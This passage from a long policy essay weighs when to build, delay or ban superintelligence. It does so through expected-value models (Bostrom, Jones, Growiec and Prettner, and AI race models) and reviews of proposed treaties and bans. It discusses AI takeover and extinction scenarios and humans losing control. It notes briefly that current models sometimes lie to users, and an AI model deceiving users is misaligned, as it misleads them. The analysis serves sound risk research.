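Weighing a short delay doesn't require Bostrom's model. At 170,000 deaths a day, 12.75 million people die in 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range. That is about 0.16% of the eight billion people alive. If AI would have saved all of those who die, a 75-day delay saves more lives than it loses only if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than about 0.16 percentage points.

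If AI would have saved only a tenth of the 12.75 million people who die during the delay, the delay has to lower the risk by about 0.016 percentage points to offset the loss of those 1.275 million lives.

| Launch risk | Share the wait must remove if AI would have saved everyone | If it would have saved a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Impossible | 16% |
| 1% | 16% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 0.16% |
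| 50% | 0.3% | 0.03% |

The recommendation on delay depends more clearly on p(doom) than most policy recommendations do. If p(doom) is 0.1%, even a wait that made AI perfectly safe would lose more lives than it saved, if AI could have prevented every death during it. If p(doom) is 10%, the wait only has to remove 1/63 of the risk to break even.

Whether a 75-day delay is worthwhile depends just as much on how fast research lowers the risk during that time. If research lowers the risk by 10% a year, the delay removes about 2% of it and is worthwhile when the launch risk is above about 7%, or above 0.7% if AI would have saved only a tenth of those who die. If the delay comes when research is fastest, at Bostrom's rate of 70% a year, it removes about 22% of the risk, and the thresholds fall to about 0.7% and 0.07%.

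A slow rollout of cures would not greatly reduce the number of deaths caused by a delay. New treatments take years to reach patients, which may make the assumption that AI would save everyone look absurd. But if cures took ten years to spread around the world, starting 75 days later would put every stage back by 75 days, and the delay would eventually cause about as many deaths as it would if the cures spread immediately. It would cause fewer if there are many deaths that AI can never prevent, or if doctors would have found the same cures soon anyway.

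The required reduction in risk is also smaller if the people AI saved would live only a little longer. Most people who die in any 75-day period are old or ill, whereas extinction would also kill children. If AI gave each person it saved ten more years, and extinction took 40 years from the average person, the wait would have to lower the risk by only about 0.04 percentage points. This adjustment disappears if AI would give everyone 1,400 years, because the old would then lose as much by dying as the young.

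Amodei's wait might delay medicine by less than 75 days, because doctors and biologists could presumably use the new model while its developer waited to build the next one with it. But the wait would apply again to each big advance. If superintelligence were four such advances away and each wait delayed it by the full 75 days, the total delay would be 300 days, during which 51 million people would die. Together, the waits would have to lower the risk by 0.64 percentage points to offset those deaths.

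### Future generations and the wish that humanity survives

Bostrom's critics object most often that he leaves out future generations. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one commenter called this perspective "deeply sociopathic" and pointed out that, under it, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the perspective as a complete guide, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and wants to know what it implies by itself. He also argued that governments seem to serve their current citizens rather than weigh all possible future people equally.

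That is true of most government spending, but many views fall between those two positions. As the commenter replied, caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive has a good life.

Another commenter reran the timing model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for later generations. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the recommended wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. The risk at launch is then about 6% instead of 19%, and people still expect to live about 1,000 years. Every delay in Bostrom's main table grows by at least four years. The advice to hurry is therefore quite sensitive to a modest concern for later generations, even among people who care mostly about themselves.

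Giving full weight to future generations would not necessarily justify delaying superintelligence forever, because another disaster could end humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the one-time risk of launching against the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. In this model, it is best to launch once another year of safety research would reduce the launch risk by no more than that yearly risk. For example, if the yearly risk from other causes is 0.1% and research removes a tenth of the launch risk each year, people should launch when the launch risk has fallen to about 1%. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that it would be rational for selfish actors to accept even more.

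The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit also objected, in the discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, that a sum of life-years leaves out other things existing people want: happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and possibly a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting, while concern for elderly parents favours hurrying, and he suggests in the paper that the two roughly cancel out. He thought AI could help people understand the world better than they do now. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end matters, but left it to a separate analysis of existential risk.

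The last answer is the weakest. The wish for humanity to continue belongs to people alive now, so even someone who ignores future generations has a reason to count it. It is unclear how strong that wish is. One commenter doubted that it is strong, citing falling birth rates and a study in which people who were asked plainly did not consider extinction uniquely bad. In the rerun of the model, however, the wish does not have to be very strong to lengthen the wait by years.

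### Killing some people to extend the lives of others

In a footnote, Bostrom says that p(doom) can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. A commenter thought this undermined the whole argument. A policy that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the survivors 1,400 years each would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. The launch-or-never model would therefore favour it, though almost everyone would find it monstrous. Anyone who cares even slightly about the future should think Bostrom's gamble is worse, because it would probably kill everyone, whereas the policy would leave survivors who could rebuild.

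Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. However, his paper's table of these thresholds is headed "Acceptable AI-risk". He said he built the other models because this one ignores fairness and the declining value of extra years. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not. The lottery would also give some people centuries and others nothing, whereas a launch would have the same outcome for everyone.

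These differences are real, but the objection does not depend on the 97% figure. In the timing model, if research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the longer waits end in a launch at a risk of about 19%. A lottery with the same odds would kill 1.5 billion people. Most people would reject that as well, and many would reject a lottery that killed 1%, or 80 million, to give everyone else a much longer life. People who think this way do not decide by adding up years of life, so they would accept a launch only if the estimated risk were extremely low.

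### Whether the cures arrive, and who gets them

The argument also assumes that superintelligence would extend lives dramatically and soon. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a forum post that shared the paper, treats this as true. Other commenters asked why Bostrom had not estimated the chance that ordinary medical research, or cryonics (freezing people who die in the hope of reviving them later), would save people without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in either would be a reason to wait longer. But he said that longevity medicine has progressed slowly and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics, and he gave no probabilities.

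He also admitted that he had picked the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. In the versions with discounting and declining value, he said, even a lifespan of a billion years would not make an immediate launch the best choice in every ordinary case.

Who receives the treatment could matter more than how well it works. One commenter imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would live 1,400 years. Humanity's average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and the launch-or-never threshold would fall from 97% to about 0.0013%. If a tenth of humanity got the treatment, the threshold would be 77%. A launch with a risk below that would raise average life expectancy, but it would be bad for the other nine-tenths, who would face the same risk of death and gain nothing.

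Some futures could also be worse than death. Another commenter feared that a few powerful people would align superintelligence to themselves and rule everyone else permanently. Bostrom's calculation treats any launch that does not kill people as a success, so a reader who takes this danger seriously should use a launch risk higher than their probability of extinction.

### Consent, and the case for hurrying

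In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says Bostrom strongly influenced his own thinking about AI, but he finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects that it counts only people alive today and looks almost entirely at their well-being instead of what they want. He thinks that if you asked an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, they would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%, and would probably find the question absurd.

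He also accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey", which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under criticism. The charge is that readers come away thinking humanity should rush, while Bostrom can say he only worked out what one perspective implies. Kulveit had the same worry, and Bostrom conceded that people might well use the paper this way.

Häggström's most important complaint is that the paper never mentions consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, but a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, though he does not demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban. When Kulveit raised a similar point, Bostrom answered that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform whoever makes the decision, just as it can inform a patient. This is a fair defence of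 doing the calculation, but it does not show that anyone may act on the result without other people's consent. A majority might also insist on a far lower risk than the one that maximises average life expectancy.

Some readers welcomed the paper. One, who also gives great weight to people alive today, praised Bostrom for facing the harm that a pause could do to billions of them, a subject this reader thought the forum's members usually avoid. Another replied that slowing down research means failing to provide a benefit, which is different from doing harm. The first reader answered that the outcome is the same for a patient who dies because someone blocked a cure, but also admitted that the case for speeding up "depends in large part on the risk being low". That is a more cautious position than the 97% threshold suggests.

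Another supporter sees advanced AI as the most promising way out of a period when nuclear war and other disasters threaten humanity. A critic guessed that such a disaster has about a 1% chance of happening each year, but would set civilisation back without ending it. If it killed a fifth of humanity, this risk would add 0.2 percentage points to the yearly death rate of 0.78%. That would raise the break-even probability for waiting from about 6% to 8% if the launch risk fell by a tenth each year.

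## Refusing to build superintelligence

In models of delay, people eventually launch superintelligence. Several campaigns call on governments to ban it, permanently or until scientists agree that it is safe. Banning it would mean giving up the wealth and medicine it might bring, so the case for a ban depends on the value of those gains as well as the probability of extinction.

### What the bans would forbid

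Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make the best-known case for a ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it, and Yudkowsky puts the probability of doom above 95%. According to Reason's critical review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, they want governments to monitor powerful computers, forbid anyone to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips without oversight, and make AI research a crime. They also want an international coalition to destroy rogue data centres, by airstrike if necessary and even at the risk of nuclear war.

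Researchers at MIRI have also drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit using more than 10²⁴ computing operations to train a model, and require approval and monitoring above 10²². The upper limit is a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the limit allows. The treaty would therefore stop companies from training many models that are far from superintelligence, though people could keep using existing models. It might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of success in making AI pursue the goals people intend.

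The MIRI researchers' case for refusing to build superintelligence doesn't depend on doom being nearly certain. They write that "even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough", because societies already take strict precautions, as in the nuclear industry, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The comparison is incomplete, because a country that rejects a nuclear reactor can get its electricity elsewhere, but one that rejects superintelligence may have no other way to get the cures it could provide.

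In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, organised a public statement that doesn't give any probability. According to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names the political strategist Steve Bannon among the supporters, and the statement has since gathered more than 71,000 signatures. Thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the organisers' own polling, 64% of people agreed and 5% backed the status quo.

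People can sign this statement without estimating the risk, but they still face the question of how much risk is acceptable. Scientists could all agree that the probability of extinction was 1% and still disagree about whether that was safe.

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent US ban on superintelligence. Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* says violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the ban would also cover systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes AI will bring medical breakthroughs.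 But current models sometimes lie to users, so a strict reading of the ban might cover products already on sale.

A permanent ban on superintelligence is harder to justify than a conditional one, which could be lifted if the risk fell far enough. If the risk is 20% today and research could lower it to 0.1% in thirty years, a permanent ban would stay in force even after the risk had fallen. Its supporters have to believe that the risk will always be too high, or object to superintelligence for another reason, such as because they think people should govern themselves.

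### How economists price the growth that a ban gives up

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), the working paper that became Jones (2024), examines when people should use a technology that could make them much richer or kill them all. The calculation starts from the value of a year of life. If a life with 40 years left is worth $10 million, each year is worth $250,000, about six times the $40,000 an average American consumes in a year.

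In the simpler of two models, each year of using AI permanently raises consumption by 10% but carries a fixed chance of extinction. Extinction would be a loss worth six times people's consumption, so a 1% chance of it is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so they should use AI for another year. At a 2% chance, the equivalent loss is 12%, so they should never start. The break-even risk is about 1.7% a year. Jones made up the 1% and 2% figures for illustration, and notes that reasonable uncertainty about the risk surely includes both.

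How long people should keep using the AI depends on the risk aversion coefficient, θ. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from more money, and a higher θ speeds up this change. At a yearly risk of 1%, they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption:

| θ | Years of use | Consumption grows to | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
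| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Poorer people should accept more risk than richer people. At θ = 2, someone with half the average American consumption should be willing to start at a yearly risk of up to 4%, and someone with twice the average only up to about 0.8%. A global ban that suits rich countries might therefore be bad for poor ones, if they would share in the growth.

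The second model is closer to the decision about a ban. People either never build the AI, and consumption grows by 2% a year, or build it and face a single chance of extinction. If they survive, consumption grows by 10% a year. They should build it if

(1 − p) × value of life with AI > value of life without AI

where p is the launch risk. The highest tolerable risk is therefore

p* = 1 − (value of life without AI ÷ value of life with AI)

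Jones assumes that 1% of people die each year and discounts the future by another 1% a year, after allowing for births. With no births, the same numbers apply to people alive today who discount their own future at 1% a year.

At θ = 2, the life ahead of an average person is worth 325 years of today's consumption without AI and about 342 with it, so p* is 4.9%. Infinite wealth from the first day would raise the value only to 350, and p* to 7.1%, because a year of life is now worth six years of today's consumption and no amount of money can raise that above seven. At θ = 1 there is no such ceiling, and 55 times as much consumption raises the value of a year from six to ten.

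### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones also considers an AI that halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. The highest tolerable risk rises in every case:

| θ | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At high θ, extra money is nearly worthless, but longer life keeps its value because a second century of life may be worth about as much as the first. This is also why Bostrom's 97% threshold is so high, as his simplest model counts only years of life. If Jones's formula uses Bostrom's 1,400-year lifespan, the tolerable risk is about 50% at θ = 2 and 48% at θ = 3, so the choice between those two values no longer matters much.

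Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the tolerable risk. Jones tries a much lower discount rate for an AI that brings infinite wealth. At θ = 2, the tolerable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if the AI does not improve health, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. If the AI halves the death rate, the tolerable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. The increase is surprising because longtermists usually argue for caution, but it assumes that without AI the death rate would stay at 1% forever. If ordinary medicine would halve it within a century, those later generations would lose far less from a ban.

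### From 45% to 0.001%

In a paper they revised in April 2026, Growiec and Prettner calculate how much risk is tolerable in exchange for faster growth. They think growth can explode only if AI takes over the main decisions from people, who are too slow. The risk they consider is therefore the probability that, if AI takes over, it will have the wrong goals and kill everyone at once. Someone who doubts that AI will ever take over could have a low p(doom) and still think this risk is high.

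In the paper's main example, consumption grows by 30% a year with AI and 1.75% without it, and the discount rate is 3%. At θ = 0.7, a planner who maximises human welfare should build the AI unless extinction is certain. The highest extinction risk the planner should accept is 45% at θ = 1, 0.28% at θ = 1.5 (misprinted as 0.0028% in one sentence of the paper) and 0.001% at θ = 2.

Growiec and Prettner say that reasonable estimates of θ fall comfortably between 0.7 and 2, and they prefer a value above 1. Raising θ from 1 to 2 lowers the tolerable risk almost 40,000-fold. By comparison, estimates of p(doom) differ by a factor of about 10,000, from Yann LeCun's 0.01% to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9%. On these figures, someone with θ = 2 should refuse to build superintelligence at any risk from 0.1% to 50%, while someone with θ = 0.7 should build it, so the exact risk within that range wouldn't change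 either decision.

The speed of growth matters much less if θ is above 1. At θ = 1.5, raising AI-driven growth from 5% to 40% a year moves the limit only from 0.11% to 0.30%.

Extinction may also come later. At θ = 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. At θ = 1, 42 years would be long enough. Hardly anyone would accept everyone's certain death in 42 years in exchange for enormous wealth until then. This is a good reason to doubt that θ = 1 with a 3% discount rate describes what people want.

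If nobody can stop AI from being built, the planner can still pay to make it safe. Growiec and Prettner calculate the share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to remove the whole risk. They use θ = 1, which gives lower amounts than the values of θ they prefer. The planner would give up 87.5% of consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The planner would give up about 25% in the main example, and at least 10% at every growth and discount rate in the paper, to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction after 50 years.

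Growiec and Prettner link this result to LeCun's estimate, but the two 1% chances combine to a risk of about 2% that applies only once AI has taken over. LeCun's figure is below 0.01% because it also reflects doubts about whether such an AI will arrive and take over. In the same model, removing a total risk of 0.01% is worth only about 0.2% of consumption a year.

The largest payments are also less drastic than they look. If consumption grows by 30% a year, giving up 25% of it forever means reaching each standard of living about one year later. Giving up 87.5% means a delay of about seven years, though people would at first have to live on an eighth of their consumption. These results support the claim that a planner should accept a delay of several years more strongly than the claim that governments could raise the money now.

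### Does θ really matter more than the risk?

Most of the 40,000-fold difference comes from the value of life in Growiec and Prettner's model. They assume that life at a minimum level of consumption is worth nothing, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. For an average American, the minimum would be roughly a dollar a year. At θ = 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years of consumption, or nearly $2 billion. At θ = 1.5, it is worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million.

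Jones fixes the value at six years of consumption for every θ, to match what people pay for safety. Applying that value to Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates gives very different thresholds:

| θ | Growiec and Prettner's tolerable risk | With Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Moving θ from 1 to 2 now changes the threshold about sevenfold, much less than estimates of p(doom) differ. Someone who puts the launch risk at 0.1% should build superintelligence whether θ is 1, 1.5 or 2. Someone who puts it at 10% should build it at θ = 1 or 1.5 but not at θ = 2. Someone who puts it at 50% should build it only at θ = 1. Deciding whether to ban superintelligence therefore requires both a risk estimate and a value of θ.

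The higher values of life could be right. The value of a statistical life is based on the small risks people accept to themselves, and they may think extinction is much worse than the same number of separate deaths. But that view needs its own defense, because it does not follow from how quickly extra money loses its value.

θ may also not measure attitudes to extinction. Economists estimate it from individuals' choices about consumption, such as how they spread their spending over time. Growiec and Prettner doubt that these choices show how much risk of extinction humanity should accept, and call the subject "uncharted territory". They point out that when one person dies from taking a risk, that person's children and neighbours survive, whereas extinction leaves nobody. Evolution may therefore have made people take more risks with their own lives than they would want humanity to take with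 its survival. Jones similarly notes that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of a tenth of the population, whereas many people feel that extinction is worse.

These doubts mostly support a lower tolerable risk. However, Growiec and Prettner also warn that a few political leaders and company heads will probably make the decision, and that their careers suggest an unusually high tolerance for risk. A low θ might therefore be more useful for predicting their decision than for judging what it should be.

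The two papers differ most in how they treat longer life. Growiec and Prettner agree that an AI which reduced mortality would strengthen the case for building it. But they argue that AI might also make other disasters more likely, and that other threats to humanity's survival are far smaller than the danger from AI. This argument addresses extinction from pandemics or nuclear war but not ordinary deaths. In their model of humanity as a whole, nothing is lost when one person dies and another takes their place. For anyone who counts only people alive today, those deaths are the main drawback of a ban, and Jones's model is the better guide.

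### A temporary ban compared with a permanent one

Jones's model compares building AI now with never building it, but the MIRI treaty and the public statement both allow people to build it later. Jones recognises that waiting may be best while the risk can still fall. The same formulas can price a ban that lasts 20 years. At θ = 2 and with 10% growth from AI, each option is better than building now if the launch risk is above these levels:

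| | AI only makes people richer | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never build it | 4.9% | 29% |
| Wait 20 years, which halves the risk | 4.1% | 16% |
| Wait 20 years, which removes the risk | 2.7% | 10% |

If AI would halve the death rate, the launch risk needed to justify a permanent ban is nearly three times the risk needed to justify a 20-year ban that ends in a safe launch. This is a reason to prefer the public statement to the permanent ban in Congress, though commercial or military pressure could end a temporary ban too early.

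The table also tests the MIRI researchers' claim that a 10% risk is enough. It is enough if AI only makes people richer and θ is 2. If AI also halves the death rate, a 10% risk barely justifies a 20-year ban, even if scientists use the time to remove all the danger, and it does not justify a permanent one. At θ = 1, a 20-year ban that removes the danger is justified only if the risk is above 12%, even if AI does not improve health.

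The MIRI researchers think a five-year halt might substantially reduce the risk but might not be enough. They prefer a treaty that permits a long halt and lets leaders end it early if they no longer need it. This makes sense if governments would actually end it early, because a shorter halt has fewer downsides. They also reject a short pause in which AI systems do most of the alignment research, because early systems might not be good enough to solve the problem and more capable ones might be dangerous.

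### Surveillance, evasion and war

None of these growth models includes the cost of enforcing a ban. The treaty would require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it in a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies would search for hidden chips. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty, even training runs below the prohibited size could need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site.

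Governments would also have to restrict research. Better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. After five years, 16 chips could do the work of nearly 3,900 today, and ordinary computers might eventually become dangerous. The MIRI researchers say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to keep the ban working. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Governments would interview these people, gather intelligence about them and encourage whistleblowers.

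Critics fear that such powers would help authoritarian governments. The MIRI researchers accept that the treaty creates some danger of this, but their main reply is that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence with almost no public oversight. This reply assumes that a superintelligence would obey its owners, which the researchers doubt, but if it obeyed nobody, the case for a ban would be even stronger. They also point out that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. The powers would still have serious drawbacks over several decades, and a government that puts the launch risk at 1% has much less reason to accept them than one that puts it at 50%.

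A ban could also fail. The MIRI researchers say the main threats are countries that refuse to join and members that run secret projects. They argue that a large project would be hard to hide because AI chips are expensive, specialised and made by a concentrated industry. On the book's website, *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* cites treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as precedents for checking compliance. Those treaties are only partly encouraging, because North Korea built nuclear weapons despite heavy pressure, and by Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, a single failure of that kind with superintelligence would kill everyone.

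The treaty's members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then use stronger means to stop a project. The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, another critical review, says that the book's proposals would have "a huge chance of starting a global thermonuclear war". If such a war would kill 5 billion of the 8 billion people alive, each percentage point that enforcement adds to the chance of war is equivalent, in expected deaths, to about 0.6 percentage points of extinction risk.

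Different risk estimates explain much of the disagreement about airstrikes. If superintelligence has a 95% chance of killing everyone, preventing it would save more lives than a war would take, even if enforcement were certain to start one. If that chance is 10%, enforcement does more harm than good once it raises the chance of war by more than 16 percentage points. At 1%, the limit is 1.6 points. These limits assume that the ban works perfectly and ignore what people lose by going without AI, so the true limits are lower. A 10% risk might justify a treaty with inspections and sanctions but not the bombing of another country's data centre.

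The MIRI researchers acknowledge that no government is ready to sign their treaty, and propose starting with transparency and measures to build trust. Roll Call reports that President Trump has repeated his opposition to what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The Sanders–Casar bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements, but its pause on American companies would take effect without them. Some people in the technology industry object to this, and Casar replies that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for binding rules, but it does not show what an American pause would achieve if companies elsewhere continued.

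## Slowing down when a rival may not

If American companies pause and foreign ones don't, the American companies may lose their lead without making the world much safer. A race is therefore the hardest case for the claim that the exact risk number doesn't matter. For most policies, a higher risk estimate means a government should do more, but in a race it can reverse the advice, depending on whether a country has more to fear from its own haste or from its rival.

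### Who wants to race, and who does not

The argument for racing is that whoever builds the most capable AI first may gain a decisive military and economic advantage, and that a rival will keep building whether or not others stop, so stopping only changes who wins. The White House stressed national leadership in its AI action plan of July 2025. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that officials privately consider a completely hands-off approach untenable, and that fears of cyberattacks had already pushed them into improvised regulation twice that summer.

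Dario Amodei wants to slow down, but according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), he thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can do so.

The argument against racing is that haste raises everyone's risk, including the winner's. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have a reason to go to war before anyone finishes it, and its makers could easily lose control of something so powerful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

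People also disagree about how bad it would be to lose the race. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the grave danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a slightly better model would turn into military domination, and why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. The case for racing depends on the answers as much as on p(doom).

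### An example where the answer changes at 4.8%

A simple model with illustrative numbers shows how the two dangers trade off. A country that leads in AI can rush, which keeps its lead but carries a catastrophe risk of p. Or it can slow down, which halves its own risk but gives a 20% chance that the rival takes the lead. The rival's AI also carries a risk of p. If that AI is safe, a future led by the rival counts as one-tenth as bad as extinction.

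If extinction is a loss of 1, the expected loss from slowing down is

0.8 × p/2 + 0.2 × [p + (1 − p) × 0.1] = 0.58p + 0.02

and the expected loss from rushing is p. Slowing down is better if 0.42p is more than 0.02, so the break-even probability is about 4.8%. At a risk of 1%, slowing down costs the equivalent of a 2.6% chance of extinction, and the country should rush. At 10% it costs the equivalent of 7.8%, and the country should slow down.

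More generally, let q be the chance of losing the lead, b the badness of a safe future under the rival, and k the rival's risk as a multiple of p. Slowing down still halves the country's own risk. The break-even is then

p* = qb ÷ [1 − (1 − q)/2 − qk(1 − b)]

as long as the rival's risk stays below 100%. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change to the example | Slowing down is better above |
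|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| 5% chance of losing the lead | 1.0% |
| 50% chance of losing the lead | 17% |
| Rival's victory is a hundredth as bad as extinction | 0.5% |
| Rival's victory is half as bad | 20% |
| Rival's victory is just as bad | 33% |
| Rival takes half the risk | 3.9% |
| Rival takes twice the risk | 8.3% |
| Rival takes at least three times the risk | 33% |
| Slowing removes 90% of the country's own risk | 2.7% |
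| Slowing removes only 10% | 20% |

All of these thresholds lie within the disputed range. The sceptical forecasters of 2023, who put the risk at 0.12%, should favour rushing in every row. Geoffrey Irving, who puts it at about 50%, should favour slowing down in every row, even if Bessent's "nothing else matters" means that a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction. The expert panel's median of 5% by 2100 is almost exactly at the threshold in the first row, so small changes in the other assumptions would change the advice.

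A careless rival can reverse the usual effect of a higher risk estimate. If the rival takes four times the risk, the case for rushing gets stronger as p rises to 25%, because each extra point of risk adds four points to the danger if the rival wins. Slowing down becomes the better choice only when p is above 33%. An official could therefore take the danger of AI very seriously and still want to race.

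Rushing may also fail to secure the lead. If it leaves a 10% chance of losing, slowing down adds only ten percentage points to that chance, and the break-even falls to 2.4%. The break-even therefore depends partly on whether racing spurs the rival on. The example also leaves out people who would die during a delay but whom AI could have saved. If slowing down took 75 days and AI could have saved everyone who died in that time, the break-even would rise to about 5.1%.

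### What the formal models assume

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of such races. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can move faster by skimping on safety. More teams and more enmity between them can make disaster more likely, especially if taking risks helps a team more than skill does. Knowing more about each other's progress can also make disaster more likely, presumably because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners. The model treats disaster as no worse than total defeat by an enemy, so it can't represent a country that would prefer defeat to disaster.

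Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, drop that assumption. Two countries each choose normal or accelerated development. The first to build artificial general intelligence gets A, the other gets B, and both pay a cost c if either accelerated. If x is the chance that a careful country beats a hasty one, accelerating is best whatever the rival does when

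(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race although both would prefer that neither did. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, where each wants to be careful if the other is. If x is 20% and coming second is a tenth as bad as extinction, the dividing line is an extra extinction risk of 3%.

However, no risk in this model is high enough to justify slowing down alone. A single hasty country creates the full danger, so once the rival accelerates, a careful country gives up its chance of winning without becoming any safer. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds, more bleakly, that both sides race however large the catastrophe would be, because it would hit winner and loser alike and so cancels out of each side's decision. The threshold in the 4.8% example likewise rises to 100% if slowing down removes none of the country's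 own risk. The case for slowing down alone therefore depends largely on whether one country's caution makes the world safer. It probably does if the cautious country is well ahead and builds the decisive system itself, but probably not if a reckless rival is about to build it.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the winner paused or raced. Each of two states can pause, which makes its own AI safe, or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. In their main case, a state that races while an equal rival pauses wins about 82% of the time. Their formulas also imply that, if defeat is a tenth as bad as catastrophe and racing keeps the same speed advantage, a state should join its rival's pause when the risk of racing is above about 4%, but should pause alone only when it is above about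 15%. A state that puts the risk at 1% should therefore race whatever its rival does. At 10% it should pause only if its rival does, and at 50% it should pause regardless.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which makes a joint pause more likely. Much of their evidence consists of expert statements, polls and summits from 2023 and 2024, so it is weak evidence about governments that now talk mainly of winning.

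Companies may need a higher risk than governments before they hold back, because they count mainly their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can each speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster threatens whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety. Let g be the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The hazard is the yearly rate of disaster, averaged in a way that gives more weight to the near future:

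- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep up a permanent joint slowdown.
- Between that level and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, racing whatever happens is no longer stable, but pacing is.

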